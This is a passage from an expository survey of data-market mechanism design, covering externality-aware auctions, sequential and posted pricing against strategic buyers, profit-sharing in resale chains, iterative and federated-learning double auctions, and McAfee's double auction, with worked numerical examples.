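In the last row, the seller earns 12 by supplying nothing. The seller earns more as the buyers can hurt each other more, even though it sells less data. Without the threat, it would earn only the amounts in the third column, which fall as the harm rises. The result therefore depends on buyers believing that the seller would hand over the data if one of them refused. A seller whose income depends on data being scarce might be reluctant to do that.

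When the harms are private as well, finding the revenue-maximising auction is much harder. Suppose only one firm cares about the data, and it cares about which of its many rivals get copies. Withholding the data from each rival is then like a separate item for sale to that firm, and nobody has a general solution for selling several items to one buyer. The best auction may have to offer lotteries. Agarwal and colleagues proposed a general solution in an earlier version of the paper but withdrew the claim after learning of this argument. Their rule is still optimal among auctions that decide whether a firm gets the data based only on that firm's value and the harm it would cause. *Data Market Design through Deep Learning* (2023) instead trains neural networks to search for good mechanisms.

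### Who knows about the harm

VCG works in the example because each firm knows how much it would suffer, but sometimes only the firm causing the harm knows how much harm it does. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with two smartphone makers that buy data to improve their products. The damage to one firm depends on its own profit per phone and on how heavily its rival advertises. The victim knows more about the damage if profit margins are secret, and the rival knows more if advertising plans are secret.

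In the second case, the seller can't get useful reports of the harm. Suppose a firm values the data at 7, and its purchase would harm its rival by either 2 or 10, with equal probability. Only the firm knows which. It values the data the same either way, so it would accept the same prices whether the harm is 2 or 10. If reporting a harm of 10 meant it couldn't buy the data, it would report 2.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that no auction can then guarantee the efficient outcome for every combination of values and harms, even if honesty only has to be a Bayes–Nash equilibrium. The best a seller can do is ignore the reports and use the average harm given the firm's value. Here that average is 6, so the firm gets the data. Expected welfare is 7 − 6 = 1, compared with 2.5 if the seller could refuse whenever the harm was 10.

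### Advice that buyers will follow

A firm that doesn't get the data still has to act, and it may guess right, which the discussion so far has left out. Bonatti, Dahleh and colleagues (2022), in *Selling Information in Competitive Environments*, study how this affects a seller who can tailor the information each firm gets.

In the main example, an online platform knows which of two products a consumer prefers, and merchants must choose which one to offer. The platform asks merchants how much a successful offer is worth to them, then sends each one a private recommendation. A merchant gains when its own offer is right and loses when a competitor's is. The platform may therefore want to recommend the wrong product to some merchants, because a merchant with no information would still sometimes choose the right one.

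The limit on this is obedience, meaning that a merchant must want to follow the recommendation it bought. If both products are equally likely to be right, a merchant can guess correctly half the time, so it would have no reason to follow a recommendation that was right less often. If it knew the recommendation was always wrong, it could do the opposite and always be right. Bonatti and colleagues prove that, in their model, merchants obey exactly when the recommendation each one gets, given its value, is right at least as often as its best guess would be. If one product suits 75% of consumers, the recommendation must be right at least 75% of the time.

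Suppose two merchants have values spread evenly between 0 and 10, both products are equally likely, and a merchant loses 80% of its value when its competitor is right. If their values are 3 and 4, giving both the right recommendation produces welfare of 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, while giving it only to the second produces 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 1.6. A seller who cares about welfare would prefer the second option, but if it always chose the option with higher welfare, low-value merchants would get too many wrong recommendations to keep following them. The best obedient rule gives a merchant the right recommendation whenever its competitor's value is at most 5, so merchants with values of 3 and 4 both get it. When the competitor's value is above 5, the seller can be more selective, so with values of 6 and 9, only the second merchant gets the right recommendation.

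A revenue-maximising seller replaces values with virtual values. If two merchants' values are 8 and 9, informing both would be efficient, but this seller misleads the merchant with value 8. Obedience also limits this, because the seller can't keep misleading merchants whose business it would rather sacrifice. The seller can still charge for exclusivity. For some distributions of values, merchants pay even when their recommendations are no better than a guess, because taking part makes their competitors less likely to be right. If a merchant refuses, the seller gives all the others the right answer.

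A merchant could also misreport its value and then disobey the recommendation. Bonatti and colleagues show that when payoffs are proportional to a merchant's private value and the values are independent, this combination isn't profitable if neither deviation is profitable alone. The seller therefore doesn't have to check for it separately. Honesty is only a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, however, and the explicit solutions assume two possible answers and two actions, which is much simpler than a firm's choice of how to use a large dataset.

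### Fixed prices and a charge for harm

All these auctions let the seller refuse a sale. Hossain and Chen (2024) instead study a market where sellers post fixed prices and anyone can buy, in *Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality*. If the harm a firm suffers depends only on what its rivals buy, it does best by choosing the datasets with the highest value net of price, whatever the others do.

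As a result, buyers can end up gaining nothing. Suppose each of ten firms can buy either a dataset that gives it a net gain of 1 but makes the other nine lose 1 in total, or one that gives it a net gain of 0.9 and doesn't harm the others. Every firm buys the first because its own gain is larger, but it also loses 1 from the others' purchases, so it ends up with 0. If all ten had bought the harmless dataset, they would have gained 9 in total.

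Hossain and Chen propose that the platform charge each firm a transaction cost of

α × (predicted harm it causes − predicted harm it suffers),

where the platform picks α between 0 and 1. A firm can't change the harm it suffers, so it now chooses the purchase with the highest net gain minus α times the harm it causes. With α = 0.5, the harmful dataset is worth only 0.5 to its buyer, and all ten firms switch. The charges always add up to zero across the firms, so the platform neither makes nor loses money. With n firms, equilibrium welfare falls short of the maximum by at most n(1 − α), plus an allowance for prediction errors. If the predictions are exact and α is 1, the shortfall disappears.

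Sometimes the harm depends on what both firms buy. Suppose two firms each choose between two equally good datasets. The first loses 1 if their choices match, and the second loses 1 if they differ. One firm always wants to switch, so no outcome is stable. With α = 0.5, the firms share the loss equally in every case, and neither has a reason to switch. Hossain and Chen prove that such markets always have a stable outcome when predictions are exact and α = 0.5, and that at least one stable outcome loses no more than n/2 of welfare.

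To set the charge, the platform must predict how much each purchase would hurt every other firm, but it doesn't need to know what firms gain from the data. With ten firms and ten datasets, each firm can buy 1,023 combinations, and each combination could affect nine rivals differently, so the platform may have to make up to 92,070 predictions. In the simpler model, underestimating the harm from one popular dataset does damage, but overestimating the harm from every option by the same amount doesn't, because each firm still ranks its options in the same order.

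Hossain and Chen suggest that platforms estimate the harm with machine learning. Asking the firms would be risky, because a firm's charge falls as the harm it suffers rises, so firms would overstate that harm. VCG doesn't have this problem, because when A pays 4 for the harm it does to B, the money goes to the seller, and B gets no compensation that it could increase by exaggerating.

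## Sequential auctions: one dataset sold again and again

Each auction described so far takes place once. But a seller keeps the data after a sale and can offer it to new buyers the next day, or sell an updated version to the same ones. In a sequential auction, the seller can learn from early bids what to charge later. Buyers who know this have a reason to bid with the later sales in mind.

### Bidding low today to pay less tomorrow

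A forecaster values each day's weather records at 10. On Monday the seller charges 4, a price it fixed in advance. On Tuesday it charges 80% of the forecaster's Monday bid.

| Monday's bid | Gain on Monday | Tuesday's price | Gain on Tuesday | Total gain | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 12.8 | 7.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Each sale is truthful on its own, because a buyer's bid doesn't affect that day's price. Over the two days, though, the forecaster does best by bidding 4, and even going without Monday's records would leave it better off than bidding truthfully. The seller earns 7.2, less than the 8 it would have earned by charging a fixed price of 4 on both days.

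The seller could instead set each buyer's later prices without using that buyer's own bids. This removes the incentive as long as there are other buyers to learn from, nobody colludes and nobody bids from a second account.

A buyer who needs the data only once can also gain by waiting. Suppose the seller auctions one copy a day, at the second-highest bid, to the three buyers who value the dataset at 10, 8 and 3. If buyers expect only one auction, the price is 8. If they expect two and don't mind waiting, the buyer with value 10 knows it could win tomorrow against the buyer with value 3, so it won't pay more than 3 today, and the seller earns 3 twice. If they expect three, the last remaining buyer will pay nothing, so nobody will pay anything earlier. Because a data seller never runs out of copies, it may find it hard to convince buyers that any sale is the last.

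Posted prices have the same problem. Suppose each week brings 50 new buyers who would pay up to 5 and 10 who would pay up to 4. Always charging 5 earns 250 a week, and always charging 4 earns 240. The seller alternates between the two prices to compare them, but 20 of the buyers who would pay 5 wait for the cheaper week. The seller then earns 150 in a week at 5 and 320 in a week at 4, and wrongly concludes that 4 is better. *Switchback Price Experiments with Forward-Looking Demand* (2024) proves that when buyers wait for discounts, no statistical method can recover the true effect of price on demand from an experiment with only two prices, however long it runs.

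### Three defences against strategic buyers

*Protecting Data Markets from Strategic Buyers* (Castro Fernandez, 2022) combines three defences in one pricing algorithm for data. The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists this design under the name Fernandez.

Epoch-Shield groups bids into epochs and learns prices from each group, which limits how much any one buyer can gain by bidding low. If ten forecasters each value the records at 10 and Tuesday's price is 80% of their average bid, a forecaster who bids 4 instead of 10 lowers the price from 8 to 7.52. It saves 0.48, compared with 4.8 when it was the only bidder. But it still loses nothing by bidding 4, so all ten have a reason to do so, and if they all do, the price drops to 3.2 again. Longer epochs also slow the seller's learning. If the seller charges 4 throughout an epoch to buyers who would pay 8, it forgoes 40 over ten sales and 400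 over a hundred.

Uncertainty-Shield adds noise to the price so that buyers can't bid just enough to win. If Monday's price could be anything between 3 and 5, a forecaster who bids 4 loses half the time. That costs it 2.75 on average, far more than the 0.48 it saves on Tuesday. But it can still bid 5 without risk and save 0.4. The noise therefore raises the lowest safe bid from 4 to 5, but doesn't give the forecaster a reason to bid its full value of 10. The noise also turns away some honest buyers. One who values the records at 4.2 would always have bought at a price of 4, but 40% of the time the price is now too high. For a given set of buyers, drawing prices at random can't earn more on average than the best single price in the range.

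Time-Shield makes low bidders wait before they can bid again. Without such a rule, a buyer who doesn't know the price can bid 1, then 2, then 3, until it wins, and each failed bid gives the seller another misleadingly low figure to learn from. If each failure means a day's wait and the records lose 1 in value every day, finding a price of 4 this way costs the buyer 3. The rule does less to deter buyers of a historical archive, which is worth about as much next month as today, and a buyer with a second account can avoid the wait. It can also delay sales to honest buyers, such as someone who honestly bid 3 yesterday but may need the data more urgently today and be willing to pay 6.

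The travel site Priceline used a similar rule for customers who named their own price. If no seller accepted an offer, the customer had to wait out a "lockout period" before trying again. *Essays on Dynamic Sales Mechanisms* models this market and finds that without a lockout, the buyer may barely raise its bids until just before the day of the trip, so most sales happen then. A dataset often has no such deadline, which gives a patient buyer even less reason to raise its bid.

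*Protecting Data Markets from Strategic Buyers* reports that its user study and simulations show how participants strategise and that the defences are effective. These results are useful evidence, but they don't prove that honest bidding is a buyer's best strategy. The defences can make one manipulation unprofitable without preventing a milder one, as in the example of the forecaster who bids 5. A simulation also tests only the strategies that someone thought to include.

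Buyers may try such strategies in ordinary shops too. In *Bargaining with Algorithms*, Porat argues that consumers can bargain with a pricing algorithm through what they choose to buy. Porat tested this by offering people a $10 gift card over several rounds, at a price that depended on their earlier decisions.

### Mobile data, which runs out

The survey's other sequential auction is for a different kind of data, unused mobile data. In *Auction-based Data Transaction in Mobile Networks*, Du, Gelenbe and colleagues consider a phone user who won't use up a monthly allowance. The user divides the rest into blocks and auctions them one after another to people nearby, who get the data through the user's Wi-Fi hotspot.

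Bids for a block arrive at random, at an average rate of λ, and each one is higher than the last by a fixed step, up to a maximum of h steps. After each bid, the seller waits for a random "considering time" with an average of 1/r. If a new bid arrives in that time, the seller starts waiting again. Otherwise it accepts the latest bid, transfers the data and begins the next auction. With a starting price of zero and steps of 1, the average income from a block is

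(1 − ρʰ)/(1 − ρ), where ρ = λ/(λ + r).

A patient seller gets better prices but sells fewer blocks. If a bid arrives every minute on average, bids stop at 10 and each transfer takes a minute, the formula gives these results:

| Average considering time | Average price per block | Average time per block | Income per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2.0 | 3 minutes | 0.67 |
| 3 minutes | 3.8 | 5 minutes | 0.75 |
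| 9 minutes | 6.5 | 11 minutes | 0.59 |

The seller must also decide how many blocks to sell on each remaining day of the month, because unsold blocks expire when the month ends. As that date approaches, sellers become more eager to sell and more users run out of data. Du and colleagues also model several sellers whose bidders move from one auction to another. In their simulations, sellers who predicted these movements earned more than those who did not.

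Because mobile data is a rival good, its seller has reason to hold out for a better offer and ration the blocks over the month. The owner of a dataset has no stock to ration, so time to consider offers would matter only if the owner had chosen to limit the number of copies. Expiry is more relevant to datasets. Traffic data, for example, may be worthless by tomorrow, so its seller can't wait long for a good price either.

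The model also leaves out the manipulation that makes sequential sales difficult, because its bids arrive at random and no bidder decides to hold back. In practice, someone who sees the price of a block reach 8 might let it go and wait for the next auction, where bidding starts from zero again. Du and colleagues do prevent bidders from profiting by tracking the time since the last bid. Under the distribution they chose for the considering time, that elapsed time doesn't help predict when the seller will accept.

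### Auction first, then post a price

*Learn then Decide* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses an auction only to learn what price to charge. In its mechanism, Maximum Auction-to-Posted Price (MAPP), the seller auctions each new dataset to the buyers present when it comes out, then posts a single price for everyone who arrives later. Buyers see a summary or a small sample beforehand, so they bid what they expect the full dataset to be worth.

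The seller divides the bidders into two groups at random and works out the best price for each group from the other group's bids. Anyone who has bid at least their group's price must buy at that price. The posted price is the higher of the two group prices.

Take one group with bids of 10, 8 and 3, and another with bids of 9, 7 and 4. A price of 8 would earn the most from the first group, so the second group faces 8, and only the bidder at 9 buys. A price of 7 would earn the most from the second group, so the first group faces 7, and the bidders at 10 and 8 buy. Later buyers pay 8. (MAPP doesn't use the raw bids like this. It first smooths them into an estimated distribution of values, and then finds the price that maximises expected revenue.)

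Honest bidding is a dominant strategy within a round. A buyer's bid doesn't affect the price its own group faces, and the posted price is never lower than that price, so a buyer gains nothing by deliberately losing the auction and buying later. If the posted price were the lower of the two, the bidder at 9 would do better to lose and pay 7 later instead of 8. Honest buyers never pay more than their value, so MAPP is also individually rational.

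These guarantees depend on buyers leaving for good after each round. Gao and colleagues give the example of Quora, which might release a series of datasets made from its users' questions and answers. A developer who wanted one release would probably want the next, and MAPP uses bids from early rounds to set prices in later ones. If the bidder at 10 had bid 7 instead, it would still have bought at 7, but the best price for its group's bids would have dropped from 8 to 7. The lower bid makes no difference to the bidder today but could reduce what it pays for a later release. MAPP is therefore open to the same manipulation as the two-day sale of weather records.

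#### How much revenue the seller loses

Gao and colleagues measure learning regret against the best price for the true distribution of values. They prove that this regret is at most proportional to the square of the largest error in the estimated density. The error is squared because revenue barely changes near its peak. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the best price is 5, which earns 2.5 per buyer. A price of 5.5 earns 2.475, a loss of 1%, while a price of 6 earns 2.4, a loss of 4%.

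With n bids and no earlier data, MAPP's regret is at most a constant times log n/n^(2/3), with probability at least 1 − 1/n. If the seller also has bids for similar datasets, it can learn what shapes the distribution of values usually takes. It then needs fewer new bids to tell which shape applies, and the bound improves to a constant times (log n)²/n. Going from 100 bids to 10,000 cuts the first bound by a factor of about 11 and the second by a factor of 25, compared with about 7 for the multiplicative-weights method that Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar use. But their bound holds for any sequence of buyers, while MAPP's bounds require values to be independent draws from a smooth distribution.

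The improved bound requires a lot of data from earlier auctions. For a sale with n bids, it assumes that the number of earlier auctions grows in proportion to n, and the number of bids in each of them in proportion to n^(3/2). If both constants were 1, a sale with 100 bids would require 100 earlier auctions with 1,000 bids each. The bound also assumes that the slope of the density is never close to zero, which rules out any bell-shaped distribution that peaks inside the range of values.

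A seller releasing T datasets in sequence uses the basic method for the first √T and the improved method for the rest. The average regret then shrinks roughly as (log T)²/√T. The theorem assumes that the number of bids per dataset also grows with T, so it doesn't apply to a seller who offers more and more datasets to the same ten buyers.

#### Simulations and spectrum bids

Gao and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated experiments of 1,000 rounds each, with 10, 50, 100 or 200 bidders per round and four families of value distributions. The version of MAPP that learns from earlier datasets had the lowest and least variable regret throughout. The version without earlier data came close only with 200 bidders. One family was the truncated normal, in which most values are near the middle, so the method seems to work for some distributions that the theory excludes. The simulated buyers bid honestly and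 never returned, so the experiments tested how well MAPP learns but did not test its resistance to manipulation.

Gao and colleagues found the same ranking with real bids from 70 bidders in a US auction of 1,614 radio-spectrum licences. They used five types of licence as the earlier datasets and a sixth as the new one. Unlike data, spectrum is a rival good, but the bids served only as a source of realistic values. A bigger problem is that they took logarithms of the bids before rescaling them to run from 1 to 10. Bids for the sixth type ranged from about $1,000 to more than $800 million, yet the logarithm of the smallest is about a third of the logarithm of the largest. A price that is nearly optimal on this scale could be far from optimal in dollars.

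### When buyers become sellers

Buyers of data can also copy it, process it and sell the result. A firm might sell customer records to an analyst, who turns them into a forecast and sells that to a retailer. The firm earns nothing from the second sale, which can affect how it prices the first.

Two papers from 2026 propose giving earlier sellers a share of later sales. Both use posted prices instead of auctions. Each owner sets a take-it-or-leave-it price, and the next buyer accepts or refuses it. Nobody reports a value, so truthfulness guarantees don't apply. The papers instead analyze the prices people choose in equilibrium when they know only the distribution of the others' values.

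*Incentivizing Data Trading via Profit Reallocation* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a chain in which each buyer can resell to one other buyer. The platform divides every payment in fixed proportions among the people further up the chain. The shares can't add up to more than the payment. Ma and colleagues call this budget feasibility, but in the terms used here it is weak budget balance.

In Transaction-Based Data Sharing, an earlier scheme that they generalise, each seller passes a fixed fraction of what they receive to the person they bought from. If the fraction is one half and the fourth person in a chain pays 8, the third keeps 4 and the first two keep 2 each.

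A share in resales can lead the first seller to charge less. Suppose the retailer will pay either 4 or 10 for the forecast, with equal probability, and only the analyst knows which. The analyst has no other use for the records and no processing costs. Without a share, the firm earns 4 if it charges the analyst 4 and always sells, but an average of 5 if it charges 10 and sells half the time, so it charges 10.

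If the firm instead gets half of whatever the retailer pays, the analyst keeps only 2 or 5 from the resale and will pay at most that for the records. If the firm charges 5, it sells half the time, and each sale brings in 5 from the analyst and 5 from the resale, for an average of 5. If it charges 2, it always sells and gets another 2 or 5 from the resale, for an average of 5.5, so it charges 2. The retailer then always gets the forecast, expected welfare rises from 5 to 7, and the analyst gains 1.5 on average.

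Ma and colleagues prove that sharing profits expands trade and improves welfare under certain conditions. In their simulated markets, profit sharing led to 120.0% more transactions and 50.4% more welfare than letting each seller keep the whole payment. If all the original trades still took place, the additional ones were worth, on average, a little over 40% as much as the original ones, which makes sense if the most valuable trades would have happened anyway.

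The analyst could also sell forecasts to several retailers, so that the sales branch like a tree. Ma, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Profit Reallocation Mechanisms in Tree-based Data Trading*, extend the model to such trees, where each owner can set a different price for each buyer. They prove, under mild assumptions, that every trade that would happen without sharing still happens with it, provided that the shares add up to at most the whole payment. If they add up to exactly the whole payment, welfare is also at least as high as without sharing. This condition is stricter because they define welfare as the sum of the participants' utilities, so any money that the platform keeps counts as a loss. In their simulations, the benefits persisted when the assumptions failed, and grew as the trees became deeper and had more branches.

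These gains all come from synthetic markets in which every resale takes place on the platform. In the example, the analyst must give up half of the retailer's payment, but could keep it all by selling the forecast privately. To prevent such sales, a platform would need some way to trace the data through later versions, or a contract that buyers expect it to enforce. The first paper also leaves collusion and false accounts to future work.

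## Iterative auctions: reaching an allocation through rounds of bids

An iterative auction also runs over many rounds, but nothing is exchanged until the bids stop changing. The rounds let the auctioneer find a good allocation without asking anyone to report in full what the data is worth to them.

VCG may require a buyer to report a value for every combination of datasets it could end up with, and 20 datasets allow 1,048,575 combinations. Few firms could work out that many values, and a firm that could might not want to give them to a broker who also deals with its competitors. A firm can much more easily say how much data it would buy at a price of 5, and that answer reveals less.

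### How repeated bids find a price

Suppose a user's value for one more unit of data is 10 − x when it already has x units, and an owner's cost of supplying one more is x. The auctioneer knows neither formula. It starts with a price of 2 per unit, asks each side how much it wants to trade, and raises the price by a quarter of the excess demand.

| Round | Price | User asks for | Owner offers | Excess demand |
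|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 5.75 | 4.25 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4.625 | 5.375 | 4.625 | 0.75 |

Each round halves the distance to a price of 5, at which both sides choose 5 units. This is the efficient amount, because another unit would cost the owner more than it is worth to the user. The user pays the owner 25 for data that the user values at 37.5 and that costs the owner 12.5 to supply. Each gains 12.5, for a total welfare of 25.

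If the auctioneer changed the price by the whole excess demand, the price would alternate between 2 and 8 forever. Smaller adjustments are safer but take more rounds, and the auctioneer can't calculate the best size without knowing the formulas.

The method also relies on each unit being worth less to the user than the one before. Suppose instead that the user needs 10 units to train a model, values them at 60 in total, and has no use for fewer. Supplying them costs the owner 50, so the trade would produce a gain of 10. But the user won't pay more than 6 per unit, and the owner won't supply all 10 units for less than 10 each, so no single price per unit would lead to the trade.

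### Owners, collectors and users

*Data Trading With Multiple Owners, Collectors, and Users* (Cao, Chen and Liu, 2017) uses an iterative auction to coordinate three groups. Owners lose privacy when they supply data, collectors spend money gathering it, and users benefit from it.

*A Survey of Data Pricing for Data Marketplaces* (2023) describes how an iterative data auction works. In each round, the auctioneer announces how bids will determine the allocation of data, what users will pay and what suppliers will receive. Every owner, collector and user then chooses the bid that serves it best under those rules and submits that bid with an amount of data. The auctioneer uses the bids to solve an optimisation problem, which gives the rules for the next round. The auction ends when welfare stops changing.

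The market needs more than one price when collectors stand between data owners and users. Suppose a collector in the example above spends 4 to gather each unit. The efficient amount is now 3 units, where the user's marginal value of 7 equals the owner's marginal cost of 3 plus the collector's 4. The user should therefore pay 7 per unit, with 3 going to the owner and 4 to the collector.

Cao and colleagues prove that their auction reaches maximum welfare, that nobody loses by taking part, and that users' payments cover what the others receive. In his dissertation, *User Behavior Analysis and Data Trading in Multi-Agent Systems* (2017), Cao also tested the mechanism numerically with prices from real data-trading platforms. These tests can show that the calculation works with realistic numbers, but not that real traders would bid as the model assumes.

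Cao and colleagues do not list truthfulness among the properties. If they did, their result would appear to conflict with the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns traders who bid strategically. Participants who choose the best bid for the rules announced in the current round act as if their bids had no effect on the next round's rules. Economists call them price-takers.

### Bidders who know they move the price

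With only one user and one owner, the user can easily notice that asking for less data keeps the price down. The owner supplies x units only at a price of x, so buying x units costs the user x². The user's gain is

10x − x²/2 − x²,

which is highest when x is 10/3, or about 3.33.

To get there, the user can ask for 10 − 2p units at a price of p, instead of the 10 − p it really wants. The price then goes from 2 to 3 to 3.25 and settles at about 3.33.

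| | User takes the price as given | User anticipates the price |
|---|---|---|
| Units traded | 5 | 3.33 |
| Price | 5 | 3.33 |
| User's gain | 12.5 | 16.7 |
| Owner's gain | 12.5 | 5.6 |
| Welfare | 25 | 22.2 |

The auctioneer cannot detect this, because an honest user whose marginal value was 5 − x/2 would submit the same bids.

The owner can use the same trick by offering 2p − 10 units, and nothing at prices below 5. Against an honest user, this raises the price to 6.67 and the owner's gain to 16.7. If both sides do it, the price still rises to 5, as it would with honest bids, but at that price neither side offers to trade anything. VCG payments would remove the incentive to misreport, but the user would pay 12.5 and the owner would receive 37.5, leaving a deficit of 25.

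Competition makes price-taking more realistic. With ten such users and ten such owners, a user who anticipates its effect on the price buys 4.76 units instead of 5 and gains only about 0.03 more than an honest one.

This reassurance depends on the data being a rival good, so that users compete for the same units. Cao and colleagues also extend their mechanism to data that several collectors and users can share. The amount of such data is efficient when the users' marginal values add up to the cost of one more unit. To get price-takers to choose that amount, an auctioneer has to charge each user a personal price equal to that user's marginal value. Economists call these Lindahl prices.

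Suppose ten users, each with a marginal value of 10 − x, share the data of one owner whose marginal cost is x. The efficient amount is 9.09 units, and each user pays 0.91 per unit and gains 41.3. Suppose one user instead claims to want only 9 units, whatever the price. The other nine are willing to fund 9 units, so this user pays nothing and gains 49.5. Misreporting gains it an extra 8.2, compared with 0.03 in the market with ten users and ten owners. If nine of the ten users refused to pay for more than the tenth would fund alone, the supply would fall to 5 units. Adding buyers therefore does not make price-taking a safe assumption when they all use copies of the same data.

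### A double auction for federated learning

In federated learning, devices train a shared model on their own data and send back model updates instead of the data. In *Incentive-Aware Resource Allocation Using Double Auction for Many-to-Many Federated Learning* (*IEEE Transactions on Emerging Topics in Computing*, 2026), Wang and Yen design an iterative auction for a market with several models and a common pool of devices. In one example, research institutions each train a diagnostic model on data held by the same medical providers.

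The buyers are servers, which each need to train an accurate model quickly. The sellers are clients, the devices that hold the data, and what they give up in a sale is energy. Servers bid for an amount of training data and a processor speed from each client.

Wang and Yen estimated how accuracy depends on the amount of data by training models on two standard image datasets. For one, CIFAR-10, the fitted curve gives an accuracy of about 56% with 10,000 images, 62% with 20,000 and 65% with 30,000. Each extra image adds less accuracy than the one before. Wang and Yen assume that every client's data is equally useful, so the curve depends only on the total amount of data.

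#### What the broker does with the bids

Apart from a scaling factor, a server's bid for data is the amount of money it wants to spend. The broker divides this by the current price to get the amount demanded. A client bids a number that represents how steeply its cost rises, and the broker divides the price by that number to get the amount supplied. The broker then raises each price in proportion to excess demand.

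In the example with one user and one owner, the user would respond to the opening price of 2 by bidding 16, which corresponds to 8 units. The owner would bid 1 in every round. The prices would be the same as before, and the user's bid would approach 25.

The broker doesn't know the real value and cost functions, so it maximises a substitute built from the bids. For a bid of φ from the user and ψ from the owner, the substitute is

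φ·ln x − ½ψx².

With φ = 25 and ψ = 1, this is highest where 25/x = x, so again at 5 units. At that point, the two parts of the substitute have the same slopes as the real value and cost, which is all the broker needs to find the efficient amount. But the bids gradually reveal more. Anyone who knew that the user's demand was a straight line could work out the line from the first two rounds.

Wang and Yen prove that the error remaining after T rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. Their proof doesn't limit the size of the price adjustments, but the example that alternates between 2 and 8 shows that it needs to. In their simulations, larger adjustments were faster, but the largest they tried made the results less stable.

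The proof of maximum welfare has another gap. It assumes that clients' costs are convex, which means that a plan halfway between two others never costs more than their average. The model's formula for computation energy, the amount of data times the square of the processor speed (up to a constant), violates this assumption. Processing 3 units of data at speed 1 uses 3 units of energy, and processing 1 unit at speed 3 uses 9, for an average of 6, but the halfway plan, 2 units at speed 2, uses 8. The auction could therefore settle on an allocation that isn't the best one, although this problem disappears if processor speeds are fixed.

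#### Simulated results

Wang and Yen compared their auction with three other methods in a simulated market of four servers and four clients. They calculated welfare from the model's formulas and did not run any federated training.

| Method | How it works | Share of maximum welfare | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative double auction | Rounds of bids until they settle | 100% | 3.09 seconds |
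| NSGA-II | A search that knows everyone's values and costs | 100% | 0.26 seconds |
| PAM-N | An auction with a fixed number of rounds | 79.1% | 1.18 seconds |
| PAM-S | An auction in which clients bid first and servers respond | 83.1% | 0.81 seconds |

Wang and Yen's auction needed only three rounds. It took the longest to compute because the simulation worked out bids one after another, whereas real bidders would do this at the same time. The comparison with PAM-S may be less favourable to their auction than it looks, since they describe PAM-S as accounting for strategic behaviour, while the bidders in their own auction are price-takers.

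The maximum was also fairly easy to find. Each client could supply up to 256 megabytes to every server, so four clients could supply a server with 1,024. In the tests that varied how much servers valued accuracy, every server got almost exactly that amount, whatever the value.

#### Who keeps the money

These limits explain why the budget balances only weakly. If the owner in the earlier example had just 4 units, the user's price would rise to 6, the marginal value of the fourth unit. The owner would receive its marginal cost of 4 per unit, so the broker would keep 2 per unit, or 8 in total. The user and the owner would also gain 8 each.

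In the simulated market, the broker's share is larger. With the default settings, each server pays about 6,700 and each client receives a little over 1,000. The broker therefore keeps roughly 22,700 of the 40,446 in total welfare, more than the servers and clients gain together.

Servers would have a strong reason to avoid paying this. In the example with 4 units, a user who claimed to want exactly 4 units at any price would stop the price at 4 instead of 6. It would get the same data for 16 instead of 24, and the broker would keep nothing. In the simulated market, a server that claimed to want no more than 256 megabytes from each client could cut its bill from about 6,700 to about 1,000.

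Wang and Yen call their auction incentive compatible, but their argument depends on the assumption that bidders take prices as given. They defend this assumption by arguing that bidders lack the information to predict how their bids will affect the next round. But the broker sets a separate data price for each pair of server and client, and a server sees that price change after every bid it makes. After a few auctions, the server could probably learn enough to bid less.

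## Double auctions: buyers and sellers both bid

In Wang and Yen's market, a server could pay less by understating its demand, because its own bids affected the price. A double auction can remove that incentive by setting prices from the bids of participants who don't trade. McAfee described such an auction in *A Dominant Strategy Double Auction* (1992) for identical goods, where each seller offers one unit and each buyer wants one.

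### McAfee's mechanism

The auctioneer ranks buyers from the highest bid to the lowest (b₁, b₂, …) and sellers from the lowest ask to the highest (s₁, s₂, …). It then finds the last position, k, at which the buyer's bid is at least the seller's ask. Welfare is highest if the first k buyers trade with the first k sellers. To find a price, the auctioneer looks at the next pair down, who should not trade, and takes the midpoint:

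p = (bₖ₊₁ + sₖ₊₁)/2.

If p lies between sₖ and bₖ, all k pairs trade at p. Otherwise the auctioneer drops the kth pair. The remaining k − 1 buyers then pay bₖ each, the remaining k − 1 sellers receive sₖ each, and the auctioneer keeps the difference.

| | First market | Second market |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers' values | 10, 8, 5, 2 | 10, 8, 5 |
| Sellers' costs | 1, 4, 6, 9 | 1, 7, 12 |
| Trades that would maximise welfare | 2 | 2 |
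| Midpoint p | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| Trades that take place | 2 | 1 |
| Each buyer pays | 5.5 | 8 |
| Each seller receives | 5.5 | 7 |
| Welfare (maximum) | 13 (13) | 9 (10) |
| Deficit under VCG | 2 | 2 |

In the second market, the midpoint of 8.5 is more than the buyer with value 8 will pay, so only the buyer at 10 and the seller at 1 trade, and the auctioneer keeps 1. A trade between the buyer at 8 and the seller at 7 would have been worth 1, but it doesn't happen.

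Honest bidding is a dominant strategy because every price is a critical value, meaning the threshold bid that determines whether a trader trades. In the first market, either winning buyer would still have won with any bid above 5.5. In the second, the buyer who values the data at 8 could have traded by bidding 9, but would have paid 8.5.

The lost trade is always the least valuable of the k efficient ones, so the mechanism preserves at least 1 − 1/k of the maximum welfare. With 100 efficient trades, it loses at most 1%. If there is only one efficient trade, the mechanism may lose all the welfare, as we would expect from the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. With only one buyer and one seller, there is also no next pair to determine the price, so the auctioneer would have to choose a price in advance.

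### Why matching units fails for data

McAfee's ranking assumes that each seller can serve only one buyer. If the sellers in the first market hold equally good datasets, and their only cost is preparing the data once, the seller asking 1 could supply all four buyers, for a welfare of 25 − 1 = 24 instead of 13. McAfee's rule would pay a second seller to prepare data that nobody needs and turn away the buyers bidding 5 and 2.

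The rule can't switch to the better allocation, because no buyer would be excluded and so there would be no losing bid to set the price. Paying the cheapest seller the second-lowest ask, 4, would give that seller an incentive to ask truthfully. But the auctioneer would have to collect that 4 from four buyers who would each prefer the others to pay.

*Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets* shows that data sellers who compete on posted prices may have no equilibrium. If each seller charges everyone the same price, some markets can't even come within a factor of 1.364 of one. For rival goods, by contrast, prices that balance supply and demand exist under standard conditions.

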